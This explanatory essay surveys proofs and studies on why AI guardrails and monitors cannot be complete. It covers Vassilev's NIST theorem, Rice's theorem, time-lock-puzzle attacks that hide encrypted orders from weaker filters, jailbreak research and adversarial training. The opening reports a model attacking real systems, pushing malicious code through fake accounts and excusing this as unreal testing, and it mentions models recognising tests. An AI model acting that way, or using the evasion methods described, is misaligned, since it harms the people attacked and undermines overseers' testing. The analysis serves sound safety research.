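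Testers would be wrong to dismiss a result altogether because the model wrote that nothing was real, since Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while it was attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better after the incident. The two explanations are better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested.

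More realistic tests would help, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a tool that imitates the conditions in which companies use agents. Models are less likely to mistake real work for a test, but people then have to search records of that work for violations among millions of ordinary actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening.

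## Proofs that no set of safeguards can be complete

Test results cover only particular models and attackers, so they leave open the possibility that a later model will withstand every attack. A proof could rule that out. NIST, the US standards institute, announced one in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), it shows that for any finite set of guardrails, or safeguards, some prompt will always get the AI to disregard them. The proof comes from Vassilev (2026), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in the May issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST and the first author of its report on adversarial machine learning.

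### Strings that no short program can print

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

Some long strings can be printed by short programs. A program can print a million alternating bits by repeating "01" half a million times. But a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Counting shows that such strings must exist. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most n bits, and each prints at most one string, so all but finitely many strings need a program longer than n bits.

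A checker is a fixed program that accepts a proof only if it is valid. Chaitin showed by contradiction that, once n is large enough, the checker can't confirm that any particular string needs more than n bits.

1. Suppose the checker would accept a proof, for some string x, that every program printing x is longer than n bits.
2. Write a program that goes through all strings and all possible proofs in order, stops at the first such proof that the checker accepts, and prints the string it is about.
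3. This program consists of a fixed part, which includes the checker, and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
4. A program of 10,020 bits therefore prints a string that supposedly needs more than a million. The proof must be false, but the checker accepts only valid proofs.

So the checker never accepts a proof of this kind, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

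### From unprovable truths to unblocked prompts

The preprint, Vassilev (2025), gives the proofs in full. It starts with a policy that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Γ is the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless request at the front and telling the model to ignore it. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p proves T. Theorem 2 states that for any checker there is a truth T, related to the policy, such that

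C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The proof applies Chaitin's argument to Γ, the set of blocked prompts. It uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt. Since Γ is infinite, this statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, but when n is large enough, the checker can't prove it for any of them.

Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it and jailbreak the system. This last step doesn't follow, because the unprovable truth concerns how far someone could compress a prompt, and a filter can work without that information. The preprint does give "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable" (Π is the policy) as an example of a truth about a policy, but the proof doesn't show that any statement of that kind is unprovable. Even if it did, a filter could block a suspicious prompt without proving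 that it is adversarial.

Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "anthrax", and a filter searches for that word. There are infinitely many such prompts, so Theorem 2 applies. For large n, no checker can prove that a particular one of them needs a program longer than n bits. The theorem holds, yet the filter still blocks every forbidden prompt and passes all the others.

Another problem is that the proof's search program, as written, goes through the members of Γ one by one, so it needs a way to recognise them. If Γ contains every harmful prompt, a program that recognises its members is already a perfect filter, so the proof assumes that such a filter exists and then concludes that none can. If Γ contains only the prompts that the system blocks, the proof shows nothing about the ones that get through.

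The simplest counterexample to Vassilev's Theorem 2 is a filter that blocks everything. The theorem applies to this filter too, but no prompt gets past the filter. A sound theorem of this type must require the filter to be useful, for example by passing harmless prompts, and Vassilev's theorem does not.

Every practical filter may still miss something. In its announcement, NIST also gives a more practical reason, that human language offers effectively limitless ways to hide harmful intent. The record of successful attacks supports that much better than Theorem 2 does.

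### Prompts of limited length

Real models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's Theorem 3 is the same claim for a finite number of prompts, and its proof is split into two cases.

In one case, programs of at most n bits can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never accepts the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove, and this one is false.

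In the other case, some blocked prompt does need a program longer than n, and Vassilev repeats Chaitin's argument. That argument requires n to be much larger than the fixed part of the search program, which includes the checker. But n can't grow freely when prompts are finite. Any string has a program that contains it and prints it, so once n is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, no prompt needs a program longer than n. The argument therefore works only for checkers that are short compared with the longest prompt. The theorem is meant to cover any checker, but it fails for some, because an enormous checker could hold a table of all the right answers.

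Nobody could build that table. As Vassilev points out, there aren't enough resources on Earth to try every prompt that fits into a modern context window. But this doesn't show that a harmful prompt gets through. The preprint also contrasts the small number of guardrails with the vast number of possible prompts, but a single rule can block any number of prompts, as the anthrax rule does.

### What NIST concludes

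Vassilev mentions Gödel in the preprint's abstract but writes only of "information-theoretic limitations" in the journal version's. NIST's announcement still presents the proof as an application of Gödel's logic, and nothing in the journal abstract or the announcement points to a different argument. No critique of the proof seems to have been published by early December 2026.

NIST concludes that organisations should give up the "one and done" approach to security. It wants them to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, keep updating the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says the goal is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. In its announcement, NIST also stresses that the proof does not show attackers how to create an exploit.

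The advice to keep updating guardrails is sound with or without the proof, but the theorem, read literally, gives no reason to follow it. If every finite set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it, so does every updated set. Updates help by making the next attack harder to find, but Vassilev's theorems don't measure that difficulty.

### When a perfect filter is impossible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, do include a condition of usefulness. They published in November but don't mention Vassilev's proof in their review of related work. They define a guard as a program that receives a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

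The main theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string. Under that assumption, an exact guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out, in finite time, whether a given string is forbidden.

To prove this, first suppose such a program exists. A developer can then use it as the guard. For the other direction, suppose somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string is forbidden. They search through prompts and the model's random choices until they find a combination that produces the string. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. They then run the guard on that prompt and string, and its output shows whether the string is forbidden.

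If the set of forbidden outputs is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and get a guard that makes no mistakes, which undecidability rules out. For the same reason, a guard that never lets a forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

Whether perfection is possible thus depends on what the policy forbids and on what the model can produce.

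| Forbidden outputs | Does an exact guard exist? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search for the phrases |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | By Gödel's theorem, no program can list exactly the true ones |
| Programs that would do something harmful when run | No | A guard would have to predict what any program will ever do |
| Any definite set, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes, in principle | A finite list could contain every forbidden output |

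An instruction such as "don't help anyone build a weapon" isn't in the table, because it doesn't define a set of strings until somebody specifies what counts as help. Amer and colleagues come closest to covering such an instruction. They imagine a reader who carries out any set of instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and no guard can pick out exactly the messages that would lead this reader to do harm. They stress that this is not a theorem about persuading people, who don't follow instructions this way.

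The last row describes real models, since their outputs all have a maximum length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect filter for any model on sale. A complete list of forbidden outputs would be extremely long, and the theorem doesn't show whether a program of reasonable size could block the same outputs.

It also sets no minimum error rate. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of use, a guard can block every forbidden output while wrongly blocking as small a share of permitted outputs as one likes. It does this by passing only the permitted members of a large, finite set of likely outputs. Finding that guard is difficult because, if the policy is undecidable, no single procedure can construct one for every such set.

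A low average error rate can still hide a good deal of harm, because attackers choose their inputs. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at no less than

α × σ × λ,

where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is an attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least damage such an output does. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 1% of those succeed, a service with 100 million uses a day would let through about 100 harmful answers daily, however well it treats everybody else. These rates have to come from measurement, since the theorem doesn't supply them.

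### Rice's theorem and a program that might open a safe

The table's entry on harmful programs is an instance of Rice's theorem (1953). It states that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers what a program does, not how it is written, so checking whether a program contains the word "delete" is easy.

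*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on governing AI with behavioural rules, uses Rice's theorem to argue that no content filter can always determine whether an output breaks a rule about meaning. This stretches the theorem too far, because it is about programs, and most of what a chatbot writes, such as a threat or a recipe, isn't a program. The theorem is more relevant to agents, which write code and run it.

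*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe.

A program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's famous conjecture is that there is no such number. Nobody had found one below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program is short and easy to read, but it is safe only if the conjecture is true, so the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program.

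The general proof replaces the search for a number with an arbitrary computation. The program runs the computation and opens the safe when it finishes, so the program is safe if and only if the computation never finishes. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program could therefore identify every computation that never finishes. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s ruled that out.

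Anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe, but watching a program that hasn't opened the safe can't prove that it never will. Other requirements are even harder to check. For the requirement that a program never leak a secret, or that it eventually answer every request, Pérez-Acle proves that no set of checkable rules can cover all the compliant programs, and none can cover all the violations.

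The programs that escape certification don't have to be huge. For any correct rulebook of n bits, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does harm, by opening the safe, only if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't certify the program, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. With no certificate to find, the program searches forever and does no harm.

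Real computers impose time limits, so a gatekeeper can always find out what a program will do by running it in a sealed environment until the time is up. No gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Certifying a program with m bits of memory can also take on the order of 2^m steps, which is about 10^30 for 100 bits.

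These proofs don't establish how often an agent will write such a program. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". He also states that the theorems don't show that deployed agents fail. A programmer who wants to sort invoices has no reason to write code that consults its own gatekeeper, but an attacker might, as might an agent trying to get past a check.

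The gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly if it can keep a checkable list that includes every program it must run and none that it must refuse. A company whose agents need only simple calculations with a fixed number of steps could allow those and reject everything else. This would block many safe programs, but perhaps none that the company needed.

Watching a program run can be easier than judging its code. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on harmful actions if those actions form a definite list and the monitor sees every action in advance and can stop it. The monitor halts the program whenever the next action is on the list. This result gives mathematical support to the fixed rules that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends for limiting agents. The method doesn't help when the harm is in text the agent delivers, because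 the monitor then has to judge the text, as a guard would.

### Building from parts already proved safe

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, which developers don't have to use. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no general test can determine whether any given model will always behave as intended. But the paper argues that developers can avoid the problem by building systems that are safe by design.

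Developers could start with a few models and operations proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, with no need to test each one. For example, an image classifier might need to output the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its network could produce a meaningless value such as 1.3, but a final step that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability.

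Engineers already work this way in some fields. Amer and colleagues mention a verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Its developers proved facts about that one program. Rice's theorem allows this because it only rules out a method that works for every program.

Melo and colleagues propose pairing an AI model with a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the model always finishes its answer, the combined system can never release an output that the judge rejects. This guarantee does not cover harmful outputs that the judge accepts. If the judge is a trained classifier that misses one harmful answer in 100, the system will release that answer. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

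Agents are harder to verify. A language model stops after a set number of tokens, but software that calls the model in a loop may never stop, and a judge that approves each output separately can't guarantee that the whole sequence is safe. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the system to stop after a fixed number of steps. Every property can then be checked in principle, but brute force is infeasible because an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible values.

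The approach also works only if combining parts preserves the property being guaranteed. Finite running time is preserved, since two steps that each finish will also finish when run in sequence. But harmless parts may not stay harmless together, because an attacker can ask for several innocent pieces of information and assemble them into something dangerous, which Amer and colleagues leave out of their analysis. Safe construction therefore works best for narrow guarantees, such as a time limit or a list of permitted actions. Melo and colleagues don't offer a set of parts for building a general chatbot and proving it harmless.

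### Behaviour that training leaves behind

The theorems so far treat the model as a source of arbitrary strings or programs. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) instead models how a prompt changes what a language model is likely to write. It argues that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can bring it back.

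They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. If the prompt resembles P₋'s output, the model gives P₋ more weight as it continues the text.

Each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by a factor of about e^β, where β measures how different the two components are. After *k* sentences, the odds are roughly

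α / (1 − α) × e^(β*k*).

If α is one in a million and β is 5, the bad component's weight is about 2% after two sentences, 77% after three, and 99.8% after four.

The theorem puts the length of a sufficient prompt, in sentences, at

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4),

where the logarithms are natural and ε is how far from the bad component's behaviour the attacker is willing to stop. Because α appears inside a logarithm, better training helps surprisingly little. With β at 5, making the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only about 1.4 sentences. Generating a thousand answers and releasing the best-behaved one has the same small effect.

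The theorem requires the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt, and the two components to keep differing by at least β per sentence, however long the text gets. People often leave out these conditions and shorten the result to "any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be prompted out". A model that has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a harmful sentence at every point, whatever the prompt, is a counterexample to the short version. Its probability of harm is non-zero, but no prompt can raise it, because the model has no lasting bad component for a prompt to bring out.

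Wolf and colleagues tested their assumptions on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from 2023. They couldn't isolate a bad component in the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that as a stand-in. From their measurements, they estimated that a prompt of about three sentences should be enough to make the original model behave badly, and it did so at about that length. Standard instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They tested for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are much milder than help with weapons.

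In the same experiment, the estimated β was about five times as large in the safety-trained model as in the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier for a prompt to single out.

These results support the proposed mechanism in one old model, but they don't establish that the assumptions hold for the models on sale in 2026. Vassilev also calls them strong and doubts that they hold in practice. The theorem doesn't cover classifiers outside the model, which might well recognise a prompt drawn from the bad component, since it is several sentences of openly bad text. For a model without such a classifier, the theorem gives a plausible reason why making harmful behaviour rare isn't enough.

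### Instructions that a filter cannot read in time

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that, for some models, filters outside the model can't catch everything. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser is a co-author.

The filter has to accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it can't block everything. It must also run significantly faster than the model. This restriction is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would use about as much computation and need a safeguard of its own.

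The main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. In a 1996 version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. A puzzle might require a billion squarings, which the solver has to do one after another. Whoever chose the primes can use a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps when n is 2,048 bits long.

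An attacker can encrypt a harmful instruction, using the solution to a slow puzzle as the key. The encrypted instruction looks like random bits, which the attacker uses to make the random word choices in an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs for less time than the puzzle takes can't solve it, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

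This works only with a model built to look for encrypted orders in the wording of its prompts. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may seem contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a weakness that had looked like a theoretical curiosity.

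The British institute has suggested a practical counterpart, which is that a strong model may understand an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read. Ball and colleagues show that, in the extreme case, no clever design can make up for the monitor's lack of computing power.

Two further theorems cover much more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, through either a shared secret key or a public key of its own, so they are relevant mainly to a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged. A theorem about filtering answers requires the harmfulness of an answer to depend on the solution to a hidden puzzle. This requirement is also artificial, although some real harms are hard to spot in a text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

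The main theorem and the one on answers assume that time-lock puzzles exist, and the other results assume that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions, but no one has proved them. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. A large quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle, but recent work has built time-lock puzzles on a version of the Learning With Errors problem, which may be hard for quantum computers too. If someone refuted the assumptions, the theorems would lose their support, but real filters wouldn't improve.

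Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters that lack access to the model's internals. Their theorems don't rule out other defences, such as Anthropic's linear probe, which reads the model's internal signals. The main theorem also assumes that the model would follow some hidden harmful instructions once they are decrypted, so it doesn't show whether better training could remove that weakness.

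## Fixable faults or structural limits

The formal proofs hold only under conditions that today's products may not meet, so they don't settle whether engineers could remove the failures that testers keep finding. People who doubt that they can often call the failures structural, inherent or fundamental. Those words can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

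### Three senses of "structural"

- A limit of principle means that no useful system of any kind could avoid the failure.
- A limit of method means that no system built the present way could avoid it. The present way is to train a large neural network on text and then adjust its behaviour.
- A limit of incentives means that developers could avoid it with methods they already have, but none does, because of the cost or the delay.

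A limit of principle would apply to every method and every developer, but a failure shared by every current model doesn't prove that such a limit exists. Hardly any cars had seat belts in 1950, which reflected what carmakers chose to sell rather than the limits of engineering. Similarly, a test that every model on sale fails is compatible with all three kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | What would support it | What would count against it |
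| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | A proof whose assumptions hold for real systems | One useful system, of any design, that avoids the failure |
| Method | The failure persists in the best-protected models despite long effort | One useful model, built by present methods, that avoids it |
| Incentives | Developers leave out defences that they know work | Developers use every known defence and the failure persists |

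During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic dropped the word "currently" from its doubts that anyone can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. This moved its claim from a limit of method towards a limit of principle, which needs much stronger evidence. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, also comes close to claiming a limit of principle. It dismisses alignment, the attempt to guide AI behaviour by human values, as "not a feasible safety goal".

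### The argument for a limit

The case that the failures will persist has five steps.

1. Developers don't write a model's behaviour as rules. The model learns it from examples.
2. The safety examples cover only part of what the model can understand.
3. On some of the rest, the model gives harmful help, and attackers can find those inputs.
4. More training of the same kind doesn't close the gap.
5. Even a model without the gap would help some attackers, because some harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones.

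Hardly anyone disputes that the behaviour is learned. The disagreement starts with how far the learning reaches.

### Abilities that safety training doesn't reach

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of the gap, which it calls mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model learns skills that its safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4, for example, could read requests written in a standard computer encoding, and it answered about a third of the harmful ones. The trick failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and less capable model, because it mostly couldn't read the encoded requests.

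Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula of InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, training looks for the model with the highest value of

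rating − β × drift.

The rating is a prediction of how much people would like an answer. Drift is how far the model's choices have moved from those of the pre-trained model, and β sets how much drift counts. The best possible model under this formula gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability in the pre-trained model) × e^(rating/β).

Under this formula, training never reduces the probability of an answer to zero if the pre-trained model could give it. If the pre-trained model was equally likely to help and to refuse, and the refusal is rated 10β higher, the trained model still helps about once in 22,000 tries. The predicted rating may be inaccurate on a strange prompt, so the margin there could be much smaller. This is a narrow limit of the method, since a developer can change the formula or add a classifier to check the model's output.

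Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. For every request, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. Claude refused all the role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, but other kinds worked. They concluded that jailbreaks are "inherent to how models are currently trained". They didn't think the problem was insoluble, and suggested bringing human values into pre-training and making safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

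Later work supports the idea that safeguards learn the particular attacks they were trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models built only to screen prompts. The best of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public test sets and 33.8% on 145 new prompts written by the researchers. Some of that drop may be because public test prompts leaked into the training data, in which case the 91.0% would not be a reliable measure of the model's ability. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combining attacks a model resists individually can produce cases its safety training doesn't cover.

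But training can cover inputs that don't appear in the training data, and machine learning depends on this. In the same test of screening models, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on the new prompts, although its overall scores were lower. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides a more direct objection. It describes a defence that adjusts selected components inside a model. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, the defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Training on plain requests and two families of jailbreak gave almost the same rate, 96.58%.

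So the coverage step is too strong if it means that a model fails on everything its developer left out, but a weaker form of it holds. The defence trained on plain requests still let through about one attack in 28, and its over-refusal rate was 10.32%.

### Image classifiers after more than a decade

The step about further training rests largely on an analogy with programs that recognise pictures. In the early 2010s, researchers showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make these programs mistake one object for another. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate altered images and train the program to label them correctly. Developers of language models use the same remedy, with jailbreaks in place of altered images.

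*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened classifiers with ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 row below gives the most robust model for that test, which uses small pictures in ten categories. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and the hardened model in its row is Swin-L, one of the strongest. Its scores come from a sample of 1,000 images reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

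| Test | Best ordinary classifier, untouched images | Hardened classifier, untouched images | Hardened classifier, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 91.0% | 79.7% | 62.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks raise the hardened model's error rate from about 6% to 25%, and the hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by about six percentage points. That loss resembles over-refusal. The tests also tightly restrict the attacker, who may change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

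The results get worse under looser rules. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at varying strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. It also describes other researchers' tests of more than 50 published defences against a stronger standard attack they had built. For most of the defences, the published robustness figures were more than ten points too high. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 also proved less robust when Gray Swan improved its automated attacker.

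Hardened classifiers also don't seem to see images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each of which made two hardened classifiers confidently disagree, one seeing a lion, say, and the other a race car. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but the average was bound to be 50% because exactly one classifier in each pair had to match any given choice. A fairer comparison is with 17 other hardened models that weren't used to make the images. These agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resisting a defined attack had not taught these models to separate categories as people do, and a chatbot that resists known jailbreaks may likewise not have learned what people consider harmful.

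People are hard to fool with attacked pictures, which suggests that the failures of image classifiers are not unavoidable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates from a small experiment that people would label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The rest are so altered that people no longer see the original object, so the realistic ceiling is about 90%, and the best classifier is about 15 percentage points below it. It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots.

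Attackers are also in a different position. The standard attacks on image classifiers use the model's internal workings, which users of a closed chatbot can't see, and the company running it can ban an account that keeps trying. The image results are therefore a better guide to open-weight models than to Claude or ChatGPT. They are good evidence that adversarial training alone doesn't produce full robustness, but weak evidence about a system with several other layers of defense.

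### Requests that look the same whoever sends them

The last step of the argument would hold even if training were flawless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, and marketing departments and project managers write the same thing every day. Because the harm is in the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model, the model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

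One limit is structural, so training cannot remove it. If honest users and criminals send identical text, a system that sees only the text must help both groups equally often. Blocking 90% of the criminals would mean refusing 90% of the honest users.

The limit applies only to a system that has only the text to go on and must either help fully or not at all. Companies can relax both conditions. They can look at an account's history or check who a customer is, as Anthropic does before it gives an organisation access to Mythos 5.2. They can also have the model give partial help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which sets out OpenAI's approach, sorts requests by whether the user's intent is harmless, unclear or malicious. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on versions of the same task that differ only in intent. A good model should answer the harmless version in full, hold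 back detail on the unclear one, and refuse or redirect the malicious one. Holding back detail limits what a criminal can get from an unclear request, but it also gives less help to an honest user who sends the same request.

The phishing example shows that every useful model can be misused. People usually use it to argue that every model can be made to give help its developer forbade, but a model that writes an ordinary email for a liar has broken no rule. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves distinguish this kind of misuse from jailbreaks, which they call "potentially fixable".

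### The engineering argument

The opposing case is that the failures are faults which sustained work can reduce to a tolerable level. It has three supports.

1. Some models cost far more to break than others, so the weaker ones lack defences that already exist.
2. Protection has improved from one generation of models to the next.
3. Ordinary software is never free of flaws, yet engineers have removed whole classes of flaw by design.

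The strongest of these is the difference in cost, which Timm and colleagues put at over a hundredfold between leading models that faced the same attacks. Competitors already use the missing defences, so the obstacle to fixing those failures is incentives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why a company might leave out a defence that works. The company pays for the extra testing and may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. Much of the harm from a weak safeguard falls on other people, and it is often unclear who is legally liable. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer has reason not to look too hard for misuse, because if it found a kind it couldn't prevent, it would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

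Even the best-protected models may have more than an incentive problem. The two models that passed the common test faced a fixed set of attacks, and British testers had broken an earlier version of one of them within hours. The comparison shows that present methods can stop many more attacks than most companies stop, but it can't show that these methods could stop every attack.

### Progress between generations

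The British institute's expert took minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* plots developers' own figures for prompt injection attacks on major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten tries fell over that period but remained fairly high.

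Newer models aren't automatically safer, however. Timm and colleagues found that Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 on biology but had about as many universal jailbreaks, or more, in each of the other four domains. Size alone doesn't make a model safer either. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that the benefit of a larger model depended on the kind of attack.

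Making a model larger may help if the developer also trains it against attacks, but the evidence comes mostly from small research models that do simple jobs such as recognising spam. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained an advantage at every model size tested, although the trend might favour the defender in much larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger models needed less computing power, as a share of that used in pre-training, to reduce an attack's success rate to 10%. But when the defenders trained against a weaker attack, no model reached that target. To make a model robust, a developer has to train it against attacks about as strong as the real ones, and can't know in advance how strong those will be.

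A failure rate can also fall steadily for a long time without reaching zero. If it starts at 10% and halves with each generation of models, after ten generations it will have fallen about a thousandfold, to roughly one in 10,000. An attacker who could make 10,000 tries unnoticed would still probably succeed.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Software engineers have sometimes eliminated a kind of fault rather than just reducing it. In the programming language C, a program that copies text into too small a block of memory can overwrite whatever lies next to it. For decades, attackers have used this to take over computers. Languages such as Java and the standard form of Rust check the size of the block, so ordinary code can't overwrite the neighboring memory, whatever an attacker types. Programs in these languages still have other bugs.

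The method works because programmers can define the flaw exactly and the language can check for it at a point every input has to pass. Harmful help has no exact definition. Prompt injection is easier to define, but a model that reads instructions and data as one stream of text has no such checkpoint.

Developers can still remove some classes of failure by design. An agent with no network connection can't break into a stranger's computer over the internet. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened because someone wrongly believed the connection was off. Developers can also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering is expensive at the scale of the internet, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful can depend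 on the context. An attacker could also paste the missing material into the prompt. Even so, filtering is the closest thing AI developers have to a memory-safe programming language, because a jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned.

The comparison with software therefore supports the view that faults can be fixed when they involve an agent's permissions or some kinds of knowledge, but it gives little support to the general promise that a chatbot will never say anything harmful.

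### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject an assumption that both arguments so far share, that safety is something a model has or lacks. They argue that whether a model is safe depends on who is using it, for what, and with which other protections in place. They write that trying to build a model that can't be misused is like trying to build a computer that can't be used for bad things.

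They would put most defences where the harm happens. Email scanners and lists of known malicious links stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies can also review an account's past activity, which they consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives, since hundreds of queries reveal more than a single query does. They argue that asking whether a model can be misused is pointless because "the answer is always yes". They would still keep red-teaming, but as an early warning of what attackers can now do.

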